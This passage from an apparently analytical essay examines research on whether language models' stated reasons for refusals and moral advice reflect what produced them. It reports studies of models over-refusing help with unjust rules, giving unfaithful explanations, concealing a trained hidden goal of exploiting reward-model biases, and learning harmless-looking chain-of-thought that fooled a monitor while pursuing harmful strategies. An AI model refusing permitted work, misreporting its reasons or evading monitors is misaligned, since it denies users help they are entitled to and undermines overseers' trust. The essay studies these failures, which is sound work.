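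The average score was 0.052 when the reasons came before the decision and 0.230 when they came after it, which means that about 53 and 62 percent of the reasons, respectively, were about outcomes. On average, the reasons given before the decision leaned very slightly towards outcomes, although Samway and colleagues write that such reasons tend to favour duties. They clearly favoured duties only when the two groups differed in gender.

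The two sets of reasons came from separate runs, so no model gave both for the same decision. The results therefore don't show that the models decided on one set of grounds and then defended the decision on another. The decisions also differed. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

This difference in choices could explain some of the difference in reasons. Suppose a model that has to decide immediately saves one doctor instead of five criminals. Its explanation can't then be that it saved the most lives, and will probably be about the good the doctor could do in future, which counts as a reason about outcomes. That explanation might be faithful if the doctor's occupation swayed the model. Researchers would have to compare runs in which the model made the same choice to find out whether deciding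 first makes explanations less faithful.

Samway and colleagues have better evidence that the reasoning a model writes before deciding is more informative than the explanation it gives afterwards. Across models, the types of reason given before the decision predicted how often a model saved the larger group, and most types predicted this better than when they were given afterwards. For example, models that wrote more about the number of lives before deciding tended to save more lives. This compares models, so it doesn't show that the reasons in any particular response led to the choice, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

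The lean towards duties may also be weakening. The researchers compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models without this training. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning model wrote more about outcomes. QwQ 32B, for instance, scored 0.18, compared with −0.09 for its counterpart.

None of these results covers refusals, because the researchers analysed only the answers in which a model chose between the two groups. If a model declined to choose, they asked again, up to ten times in total.

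### Reasons that come with the answer

The reasons AI models give for their moral verdicts tend to sound impressive, whichever model wrote them. Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma about stealing a drug. They used other models to sort the responses into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about avoiding punishment, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles such as universal rights.

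The judges placed 86 percent of the models' responses in Kohlberg's top two stages, compared with about 20 percent of human adults. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged above stage 5. Asking the models to think step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models learn the language of these stages because people and automated raters reward it. They acknowledge that the highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say, so a high score may reflect little beyond that training. The judges were themselves language models with similar training.

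So if a model cites human dignity when it refuses, we learn little about that particular refusal, because the model would probably have used similar language to defend a different answer. The reason may still be true, but to find out, we need to know how the models' stated reasons relate to their choices.

Kasat and colleagues found a fairly strong association between the stage of a model's justification and the stage of its choice (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two broadly matched for most models. Three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, had the largest mismatches, often giving high-stage justifications for lower-stage choices. Two large models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the smallest.

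The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify people's arguments, not their choices. Two people may both oppose Heinz's theft, one because he would go to prison and the other because everybody benefits from secure property rights, and their arguments would belong to very different stages. Anyone who classes a choice as low-stage has to decide which arguments belong with it, so some apparent mismatches may be good arguments for choices that the scoring associated with bad ones. A match doesn't prove much either, since a model could settle on an answer and then write a justification to fit it.

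Models have many justifications to draw on. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the considerations a good answer should cover. When they asked three leading models to write their own lists, these covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' considerations. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored 68 to 72 percent.

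The exact figures may be too high. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2 percent, almost as much as the leading models, which suggests that many of the considerations were easy to think of or that the automated judge was lenient. But the gap between the lists and the ordinary answers suggests that models can produce many more reasons than they mention. A model that refuses the tenant could probably offer a dozen reasons, so the one it gives is selected from many. Likewise, when GPT-4o refused requests without giving a reason in the tests described earlier, it probably could have given one.

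Researchers have seldom looked inside a model to check the reason it gives for a refusal, but one example in Anthropic's study comes close. A trick prompt got Claude to start explaining how to make a bomb. Claude finished its sentence and then said it could not provide detailed instructions. The study found that Claude had internally recognized the request as dangerous well before it refused, but kept going partly because other patterns in the model favoured completing a grammatical sentence. An explanation that cited only the danger would have been correct about why Claude refused without covering why it didn't refuse sooner.

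### Refusing to help with an indefensible rule

When a person keeps a verdict after losing the argument for it, other people can at least hear the argument. To look for something similar in models, Pattison and colleagues checked whether model responses discussed the merits of the rule the user wanted to evade. Of the responses that withheld help with evading an indefensible rule, 56.5 percent discussed the rule's merits.

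The measure recorded only whether a response treated it as an open question whether the rule should be obeyed, not whether the model admitted that the rule was unjust. A refusal would count if the model told the tenant that her landlord's ban on visitors of one nationality was probably unlawful, but also if it examined her objection and concluded that the ban was legitimate. In their discussion, Pattison and colleagues come close to treating the result as the share of refusals that admitted injustice when they write that models often recognize a rule's weakness and refuse anyway.

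The 56.5 percent figure is probably too high even as a count of discussions. Two human reviewers checked a sample of the automated judge's decisions and found that it labeled responses as containing discussion too often, but they almost always agreed when it found none. So in more than two-fifths of refusals, the model didn't consider whether the rule deserved to be followed.

By our calculation from the published figures, 74 percent of the responses that discussed the rule withheld help, compared with 77 percent of those that didn't discuss it. If the discussion had determined whether the model helped, we would expect a much larger difference, since all these rules were indefensible and a fair discussion should usually have favoured the user. However, the comparison combines 18 model configurations, some far more willing to help than others, so it could hide a stronger relationship within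 a particular model.

A model can also agree that the rule is unjust and still refuse without contradicting itself. A friend might agree with the tenant about the landlord but decline to help her because she could lose her home if he found out. The judge marked about 70 percent of the responses that withheld help as citing a harm that didn't depend on the rule, such as legal trouble for the user. It overcounted these too, but many refusals evidently did cite such a harm. Nobody tested whether the model would help once the harm was removed, so we don't know how often the harm was the real reason.

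The merits of a rule did make some difference to whether models helped. As a control, Pattison and colleagues included requests to evade rules that were fair and properly applied. Models helped with 4.2 percent of these, compared with 24.6 percent of the requests about indefensible rules. Among requests that needed no dangerous knowledge, the gap was 33 percentage points. The control requests used different scenarios, so other features may account for part of the gap, but the injustice of the rules very likely accounts for some of it. "Blind refusal" is therefore too strong a name for the average behaviour of these models.

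The gap also depends on the model. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests about indefensible rules, the highest rate of any configuration, but it also helped people evade a third of the fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 11 percent of the requests about indefensible rules. The tenant has some reason to doubt either kind of model when it says it weighed the merits of the rule, because Grok 4 often helps whatever the merits are and GPT-5.4 usually refuses.

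Researchers have linked refusal to identifiable signals inside models, and a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which Pattison and colleagues cite, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether to refuse it. If so, a model could in principle represent the tenant's request as harmless and still refuse it. Its moral language could still be meaningful, however. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that moral concepts such as fairness and loyalty also have identifiable representations inside models, and that these affect the moral answers models give.

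### What changes a moral verdict

If a model's reasons produce its verdicts, the verdicts should change when relevant facts change and stay the same otherwise. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* with 48,000 simulated conversations. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas, half from everyday human life and half that an AI agent might face. In each one, a scripted user asked whether to do something and gave one reason for it and one against. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated an opinion, and whether the user later brought up something new.

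They ran every version on four of the strongest models at the time: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model then rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

The models' advice rightly changed in response to new facts that bore on the decision, but not in response to remarks about the weather. In one example, a model advises the user to expose unethical practices at a holiday resort, and the user replies that there is no internet connection and only two hours before departure. The researchers chose new facts like these to count against the model's first answer. The facts moved its advice on the everyday dilemmas by as much as 0.66 points, so the models weren't simply repeating their first verdict.

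Claude's advice was the most resistant to change. On the AI dilemmas, new reasons for acting moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average and usually didn't change its recommendation, although it still responded to new reasons against acting. The ratings alone don't show whether Claude was ignoring good reasons or applying a cautious rule about what AI agents should do, which the new reasons weren't strong enough to override.

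The advice also depended on how the reasons were presented, which shouldn't matter. Changing only the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation on whether to act in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons between two messages instead of putting them in one reversed it in 10 to 24 percent. When the user gave the reasons in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to whichever came last. A model that explains its advice by the merits of the case therefore leaves out something that affected the advice, as the philosophers in the order experiments presumably did.

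These figures may exaggerate how easily models reverse their answers. The researchers used dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, so a small influence may have been enough to change an answer. They also ran each conversation only once, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Their settings kept random variation low, but answers from companies' systems still vary a little. Chance doesn't explain why the later reason had more influence, though.

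The user's own opinion affected the models' advice less than their reputation for flattery might suggest. On average, it moved the advice of GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale. Claude's advice did not shift significantly. Changes on some individual dilemmas were much larger, at up to 1.5 points.

Tennant and colleagues argue that the models adjusted both their verdicts and their justifications to the user. They used another model to detect language that vindicated the user's view, such as reasoning that would let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. This language was more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the very next reply. Part of that increase is inevitable, because a model can hardly vindicate a view that nobody has expressed. The models whose advice shifted most also used this language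 most, which is more informative, but with only four models the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The conversations were about advice, and models may behave differently when they refuse, since developers train them specifically to refuse certain requests. The new facts also gave the models a reason to reconsider, but the reason they had already given still applied. In the interviews about Julie and Mark, by contrast, the experimenter tried to rebut each reason the participant gave.

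A similar test on a model would start with a refusal like the one the tenant received. The researcher would answer the model's reason, check that the model accepted the answer, and ask again, repeating this until the model helped, gave a reason the researcher couldn't answer, or admitted that it had none. Because models can produce so many reasons, the researcher should probably expect few admissions and watch instead for a model that keeps replacing one reason with another. The test would also need a comparison in which the researcher pushed just as hard without answering the reasons, since the model might help because of the pressure alone.

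### Explanations on request

If the tenant asks the model afterwards why it refused, the answer is useful only if the model can report on its own workings. Anthropic's research includes a simple case in which a model could not. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and, in parallel, working out that its last digit was 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

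Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. The same could be true of refusals, if training shapes what a model refuses while the model learns from human writing what reasons to give. In that case, its explanation will be right only when it happens to refuse for the reasons people usually give.

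A conventional explanation can be right. When the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found that it first represented that Dallas is in Texas and then connected this with Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so Claude was using the intermediate step to produce its answer. If Claude had said that it identified the state and then recalled its capital, that explanation would have been faithful, but it would have sounded no more convincing than the false one about carrying the 1.

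A model may also fail to report a cause that researchers can detect inside it. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automated systems that rate models' answers during training. Unlike in the arithmetic case, where Claude answered readily but incorrectly, this model was reluctant to reveal its goal when the researchers asked about it directly, but they found signs of the goal inside the model.

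## The argument from human precedent, premise by premise

People also refuse things and give the wrong reason, and nobody concludes from this alone that they were wrong to refuse. This suggests a defence of AI objections in five steps:

1. People often reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it later.
2. The reasons models give for refusing often misreport what produced the refusal.
3. These two gaps between verdict and reason are alike in the respects that matter.
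4. A gap that is ordinary in people does not by itself discredit an objection.
5. So the gap does not by itself discredit an AI's objection either.

The argument as it stands has a flaw, because step 1 is about timing and step 2 is about accuracy. Anna can blame Robert first, look for a reason afterwards, and still find the true one. For the two gaps to be alike, step 1 has to make the stronger claim that the reasons people find later are often not what caused their judgments.

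### How well the evidence supports the first two steps

People react to moral events very quickly, usually before they could have reasoned about them in words. It is less clear that these reactions are complete verdicts, and there is even less evidence that people usually make up their reasons afterward. Choice blindness experiments show that people can sincerely defend an opinion they never gave, but the experimenters had to trick them into it. In Dahl and Waltzer's research, far fewer people condemned pushing a man to his death once the reason they had often given no longer applied. People sometimes misreport their reasons without knowing it, but nobody has measured how often they do so in ordinary moral disagreements.

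The evidence that models misreport their reasons in general is stronger. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which researchers added a hint to the prompt that gave an answer. The models usually adopted that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. In another study, R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, so the rate depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, caution that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

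Both models date from early 2025, and the hint experiments weren't about refusals. The evidence on refusals is mainly a few examples that researchers have traced inside a model, and signs that what a model writes about a rule has little bearing on whether it helps. Step 2 is a reasonable extrapolation from this evidence, but researchers haven't yet tested it directly.

The respects that matter for step 3 depend on why we tolerate the gap between verdict and reason in people. A person's verdict may reflect past learning that they can't put into words. A reason they find later may come to govern what they do, and other people can challenge it. The comparison should show whether the same is true of models.

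### Where the verdict comes from

A student's condemnation of Julie and Mark may come partly from evolution and partly from years of hearing other people call incest wrong. According to the categorization account, that repetition alone would be enough to make her verdict quick and firm, even if she had never heard an argument for it. A model's refusal may have a similar history. If its training paired many requests for secrecy with refusals, a phrase like "without the landlord finding out" could be enough to trigger another refusal.

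Models may also absorb something more useful from human writing. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that learning from large amounts of text can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral instruction. A refusal might then draw on the experience of many writers, much as Railton thinks a person's unease draws on her own experience. Tests by Pattison and colleagues show faint signs of this. Models seem slightly sensitive to what is wrong with a rule, since they helped with 32.9 percent of requests when whoever imposed the rule had no standing to do so, compared with 22.7 percent when the user's case deserved an exception.

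But companies choose which requests their models should refuse. They may want to protect other people, avoid blame, or both. If a refusal only protects the company, the tenant learns nothing about right and wrong from it, however firmly the model refuses. Parents and churches also instil moral verdicts on purpose, sometimes for their own benefit, so the difference is one of degree, but few people get nearly all their training from a single institution with a commercial interest in the result.

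### Where the justification comes from

People and models both draw their justifications from familiar explanations. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people report whichever cause seems plausible, and a model produces the kind of explanation that was common in its training text or that raters preferred. Both also adapt their reasons to the audience. Yu and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models fitted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

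The reasons have different effects afterwards. Anna's complaint about Robert's broken promise can commit her to keeping her own promises. Some experimental evidence suggests that giving reasons changes people in this way. Strandberg and colleagues led people to believe they had opposed a policy statement they had in fact endorsed. Many didn't notice, and their attitudes shifted toward the view they thought they had expressed. The shift was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

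The reason a model gives can affect the rest of the conversation, because the model processes its earlier replies before writing the next one. After the conversation ends, the reason normally has no effect unless the product stores it or the developer uses the conversation for training. A model that tells one tenant it cares about the other residents is no more likely to consider them when the next tenant asks. People can make a false reason true by starting to live by it, but models mostly can't.

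Developers could reward models for explanations that match their behaviour, but Barez and colleagues report that attempts to train models to be faithful have had only partial success. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model partly on what a monitor found in its chain of thought, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies. People who expect punishment for their real reasons also learn to give harmless-sounding ones.

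### Fluency

Confabulation, in which someone gives a false account of their reasons and believes it, is a closer precedent for what models do than dumbfounding is. Dumbfounding is a poor precedent because dumbfounded people fall silent or admit that they have no reason, while models seldom fail to produce one.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly, suggesting that language models may show "a structural analog of confabulation" when they produce plausible explanations unconnected to the real causes. Its human examples include patients with certain brain lesions, who explain their behaviour confidently but wrongly. The paper is right to claim only a structural likeness, because the patients are sincere and it is doubtful whether a model can be.

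When people fall silent, the listener can tell that something is missing. Models give no such warning, and even a frankly self-critical explanation from one may mean little. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models could judge a writer's age from the writing. At the end of most sessions, the researchers revealed the correct answer and asked the model to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used a word such as "stereotype", for instance to describe how it had taken enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. In independent sessions, it was also the least accurate model and the most confident.

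The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model judged. Its evidence doesn't quite show this, because DeepSeek may have relied on stereotypes, which would make its confession correct. The confession also couldn't have improved the next judgment, since the model carried nothing over between sessions. The result does show that a model can describe a fault well without becoming less prone to it.

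Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in people too. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite an analysis of choice blindness that found few systematic differences between the explanations people gave for their real choices and for choices they had never made. They also describe a 2021 brain-computer interface experiment in which people's reports drew both on internal evidence of what they had decided and on what the experimenters told them. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

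So people don't invent their explanations out of nothing, even when those explanations are wrong. Whether models use internal evidence in a similar way is an open question. Claude apparently didn't when it described the school method of addition instead of the method it had used.

### Persistence under challenge

Dumbfounded people keep their verdict even as they abandon their reasons and offer new ones. A model that refuses the tenant twice appears to do much the same. But models often change their moral advice for poor reasons, such as the order in which the user presents two considerations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made models' verdicts only slightly more stable.

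Asking a model for a reason can change its answer. In an experiment about affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. Having to give reasons may affect people too. A review of 94 studies, cited by Šekrst and Geld, found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but that having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance. The review measured how well people did at tasks, so it doesn't show that their moral verdicts change as easily as a model's answers.

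A model's firm refusal may therefore reflect its refusal training more than any settled moral view. If its advice about a holiday resort can depend on which consideration came last, we shouldn't read much conviction into its firmness about the back door. The tenant can also start a new conversation and leave out the phrase about the landlord, whereas a caretaker would remember her first request.

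### Openness to inspection

Researchers can study a model's refusal in ways that would be impossible with a person. They can rerun it hundreds of times, change a single word of the prompt, or alter the activity inside the model, and see whether the refusal changes. This gives us a better chance of finding out if the model's stated reasons are false. But the best methods are slow, and quicker ones may again leave us with false explanations.

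Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are one of the quicker methods. One copy of a model turns a pattern of internal activity into an English description, and a second copy turns the description back into activity. Training brings the restored pattern as close as possible to the original. In the models Anthropic studied, the restored patterns captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

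Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a pattern without correctly explaining what the pattern does. In the tenant's case, the description might include the claim that the pattern appears when people talk about landlords and secrecy, and the claim that the model is worrying about the other residents. If the claim about secrecy were enough to restore the pattern, the claim about worry would pass the test even if it were false. A researcher who relied on it would then mistake a plausible reason for the real one, as the tenant did.

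A better check is to alter the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description of a model's activity partway through a couplet suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and used the resulting difference to alter the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. A similar experiment could show whether a pattern that supposedly represents danger to the residents influences a refusal.

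### How the removal test can mislead

The model may have refused the tenant again because it doubted her assurances, so the danger to the other residents may still have been its real reason, even though the second refusal suggested otherwise. Royzman's students also kept their verdict after hearing that no harm had occurred, and most of those who condemned the siblings doubted that this was true.

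Suppose the model refuses whenever it estimates the risk to other residents at above 5 percent. After the tenant's first message, the estimate is 40 percent. Her assurance lowers it only to 15 percent, because people who want something often say nobody will get hurt. The model refuses both times, so the removal test gives a difference of zero, even though the danger is the only cause of the refusals. If she had said she lived alone in a detached house, the estimate might have fallen to 1 percent, and the model would have helped.

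Other errors are possible. Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that when researchers block one route to an answer inside a model, another can take over. In one example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working didn't stop it from giving 12 as the square root of 144. Similarly, the danger might have produced the tenant's first refusal, and the secrecy might have produced the second. Anna might likewise drop one complaint about Robert and adopt another that hadn't bothered her before.

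The assurance can also raise new suspicions. A message stressing that all the other flats are empty might suggest a burglary, and the careful list of precautions in the incest story may have had a similar effect on readers. If the model agrees to help, pressure alone may explain it, so the test needs a comparison with equally insistent but irrelevant remarks, such as that the door is green.

To interpret the result, we need to know how much danger the model still expected.

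| After the assurance, the model | Its estimate of the danger | Likeliest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| still refuses | still high | The test hasn't removed the danger, which may be the real reason. |
| still refuses | close to zero | Something else is now enough to produce the refusal. |
| helps | close to zero | The danger was probably the reason, unless irrelevant remarks work just as well. |
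| helps | still high | Something else changed the answer, such as pressure from the user. |

The estimate is hard to determine. If researchers ask the model, they get another self-report, which may be no more accurate than the reason they were trying to check. Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question either. Šekrst and Geld discuss attempts to detect whether a model believes it is being tested. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, the internal sign of this belief changed as expected, but it might have tracked how artificial the prompts were rather than any belief. Likewise, a signal that weakens when the tenant says the flats are empty could be responding to the word "empty".

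A researcher could instead ask for something that depends on the same fact. For instance, the tenant might say she smells gas and ask what to do. If the model tells her to warn the people in the other flats, it hasn't accounted for the fact that nobody is there.

This is easier to test cleanly in models than in people. The researcher can copy the conversation up to the assurance, then ask one copy for help with the door and another about the gas, so neither answer affects the other. Royzman and colleagues had to ask the same students their questions one after another, and couldn't rule out that the early answers had shaped the later ones.

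### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Step 4 is that a gap that is ordinary in people doesn't by itself discredit an objection. To apply this to models, we have to assume that people and machines should meet the same standard. Philosophers have debated this assumption mostly for software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or parole.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue against holding machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. We accept a judge's reasons for a sentence even though they don't reveal the mental processes behind it, and people are often wrong about such processes. Zerilli and colleagues think software should give similar explanations, such as which factors counted most, and that we shouldn't insist on an account of its inner workings. They think the standard should depend on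 what is at stake, but they would allow a stricter one for machines that had become much more accurate and less biased than people.

People do seem to demand more explanation from algorithms than from other people. Young (2022) describes research by psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest this is because people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. If that mistake were the only basis for the double standard, we should drop it.

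Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) offer better grounds in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They discuss the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong signal to the software controlling the plane's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. An engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, though we could also say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. A developer is in a similar position with the tenant's refusal. If the developer accepts the danger to the residents as the explanation, nobody will look at how the model responds to talk of secrecy.

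Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that control brings responsibility. We can't easily change the wiring of another person's brain, but developers can design algorithms as they like, so we should expect more of them. They regard this as a default that other considerations can override. For example, a strict rule might keep a powerful but opaque system from being used where it could lead to a breakthrough.

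The last argument concerns systems whose workings don't correspond to ordinary reasons. Software might recognize dogs in photographs by a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Any explanation in everyday terms would be an approximation, and nobody could verify that it was faithful. The same may be true of some of a language model's refusals, but the problem is easier to overlook there because the model can always produce an explanation in everyday terms.

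Günther and Kasirzadeh have the better case about what developers should have to find out and disclose. But a refusal can be right even if its explanation falls short of that standard. If the tenant had been asking how to get into someone else's flat, the model would have been right to refuse, whatever caused the refusal. *Justifiability and AI* draws on the related distinction between the reasons that motivate a decision and those that support it, and argues that it is worth trying to make algorithms justifiable.

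Our tolerance of human objectors also has a basis that may not extend to models. The Supreme Court protected Thomas's religious freedom because his belief was sincere, however badly he explained it. A similar basis would exist for a model only if it had a conscience, or interests that refusing would protect, and nobody has established that it does. The more modest point that a bad explanation doesn't prove a moral judgment wrong still applies to models.

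Being common among humans does not excuse a fault. Many of the prejudiced participants in the college admissions study seem to have changed their criteria to suit the applicant's race, and no rejected applicant would excuse this because many people do it. Institutions try to limit the problem with anonymous marking, written records and appeals. If models have the same fault, the human precedent is a reason to subject them to similar checks.

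Leaving users to judge the reasons for themselves probably won't be enough. Zerilli and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing. If an empty reason can satisfy people, users will rarely seriously challenge a model that always gives a plausible one.

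### One fault in many copies

A caretaker who wrongly turns the tenant away affects the people in one building, and a different caretaker might help her. If a model refuses because of a particular phrase, every copy is likely to refuse everyone who uses it. Suppose each caretaker independently has a 10 percent chance of objecting for a bad reason. The chance that two of them both do so is 1 percent. Copies of a model share its flaws. If the model has a 10 percent chance of having such a flaw, the chance that two copies both object because of it is still about 10 percent, so asking again provides almost no protection.

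On the general point about scale, Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions, as when a national supreme court's ruling binds everyone in similar circumstances. They conclude that high stakes call for a high standard, whoever is deciding. This is a good answer, and a supreme court shares the other drawback, that nobody is left to give a second opinion. But such courts usually publish detailed reasoning and dissenting opinions. By Zerilli and colleagues' own principle, a model that answers millions of people should face more scrutiny than a caretaker.

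Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, the hidden processes behind human decisions are more stable, more uniform and safer than those behind AI decisions. An AI system might carry out its instructions in a strange way that no person would choose. It might also copy existing forms of discrimination and add new ones that are harder to detect.

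Hill is too generous to people. In the early study of harmless offences, moral verdicts varied widely between social classes, and the hidden processes behind human decisions include prejudices like the landlord's. But he is right that we have long experience of how people go wrong. We have much less experience with any particular model, and the next version may behave differently.

The refusal rates support his point about variety. Grok 4 was far more willing than the GPT-5.4 models to help people evade indefensible rules. The models' language probably varies much less than their behavior. Kasat and colleagues found that the high-minded justifications of all 13 models they studied were "near-robotic" in their consistency across dilemmas, unlike people's, which they explain with what they call the moral ventriloquism hypothesis. If models that behave so differently give such similar reasons,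 a tenant can learn little about the model she is dealing with from the reason it gives her.

### Three verdicts on the comparison

If misreported reasons in models have no real counterpart in people, step 3 is false and the human precedent is irrelevant. Hill's argument points this way, and so does the arithmetic example, in which Claude apparently learned its method and its explanation separately. But the general cause that Barez and colleagues suggest is hardly unique to machines. They suggest that models compute along many paths at once, while a written explanation can follow only one of them, so it leaves out influences that mattered. People also do a great deal of mental work that they can't put into words, and Barez and colleagues see "interesting parallels to human cognition" in this mismatch.

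Others might say that models show the ordinary structure of moral judgment, in which one process produces the verdict, another produces the explanation, and the two are only loosely connected. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* comes closest to this view. The description fits the evidence, but it is too broad. It also fits a press officer who explains a minister's decision without knowing how she reached it. We make allowances for a minister who is confused about her own motives because she is at least trying to report them, whereas the press officer is only saying what sounds right. A model that explains a refusal on request may be closer to the press officer.

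The best-supported conclusion is that the two gaps look similar but have partly different causes. Šekrst and Geld compare model explanations with choice blindness but insist that the mechanisms differ. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* similarly warns that examining a model's internal representations isn't enough to establish that it shares a mechanism with people. Step 3 therefore holds for some purposes and fails for others. The human research is a good guide to what can go wrong and how to test for it, including the danger that a judge doesn't believe the experimenter's assurances. It offers much less support for trusting a model's verdict, because that trust depends on how the verdict arose and whether the stated reason will influence the model later.

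Step 5 is true on all three verdicts, but it doesn't need the human precedent. A false account of what caused a refusal doesn't by itself show whether the refusal was right or wrong. To give a model's unexplained objection some weight, we would need evidence that the model tends to refuse requests that are actually wrong, even when its stated reasons don't identify what is wrong with them, much as people's ratings of the trolley stories followed a principle that most of them couldn't state. Pattison and colleagues found a little evidence of this, since models helped more often with evading indefensible rules than fair ones. But the models still usually withheld help when the rule was indefensible, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the tenant was asking for anything wrong.
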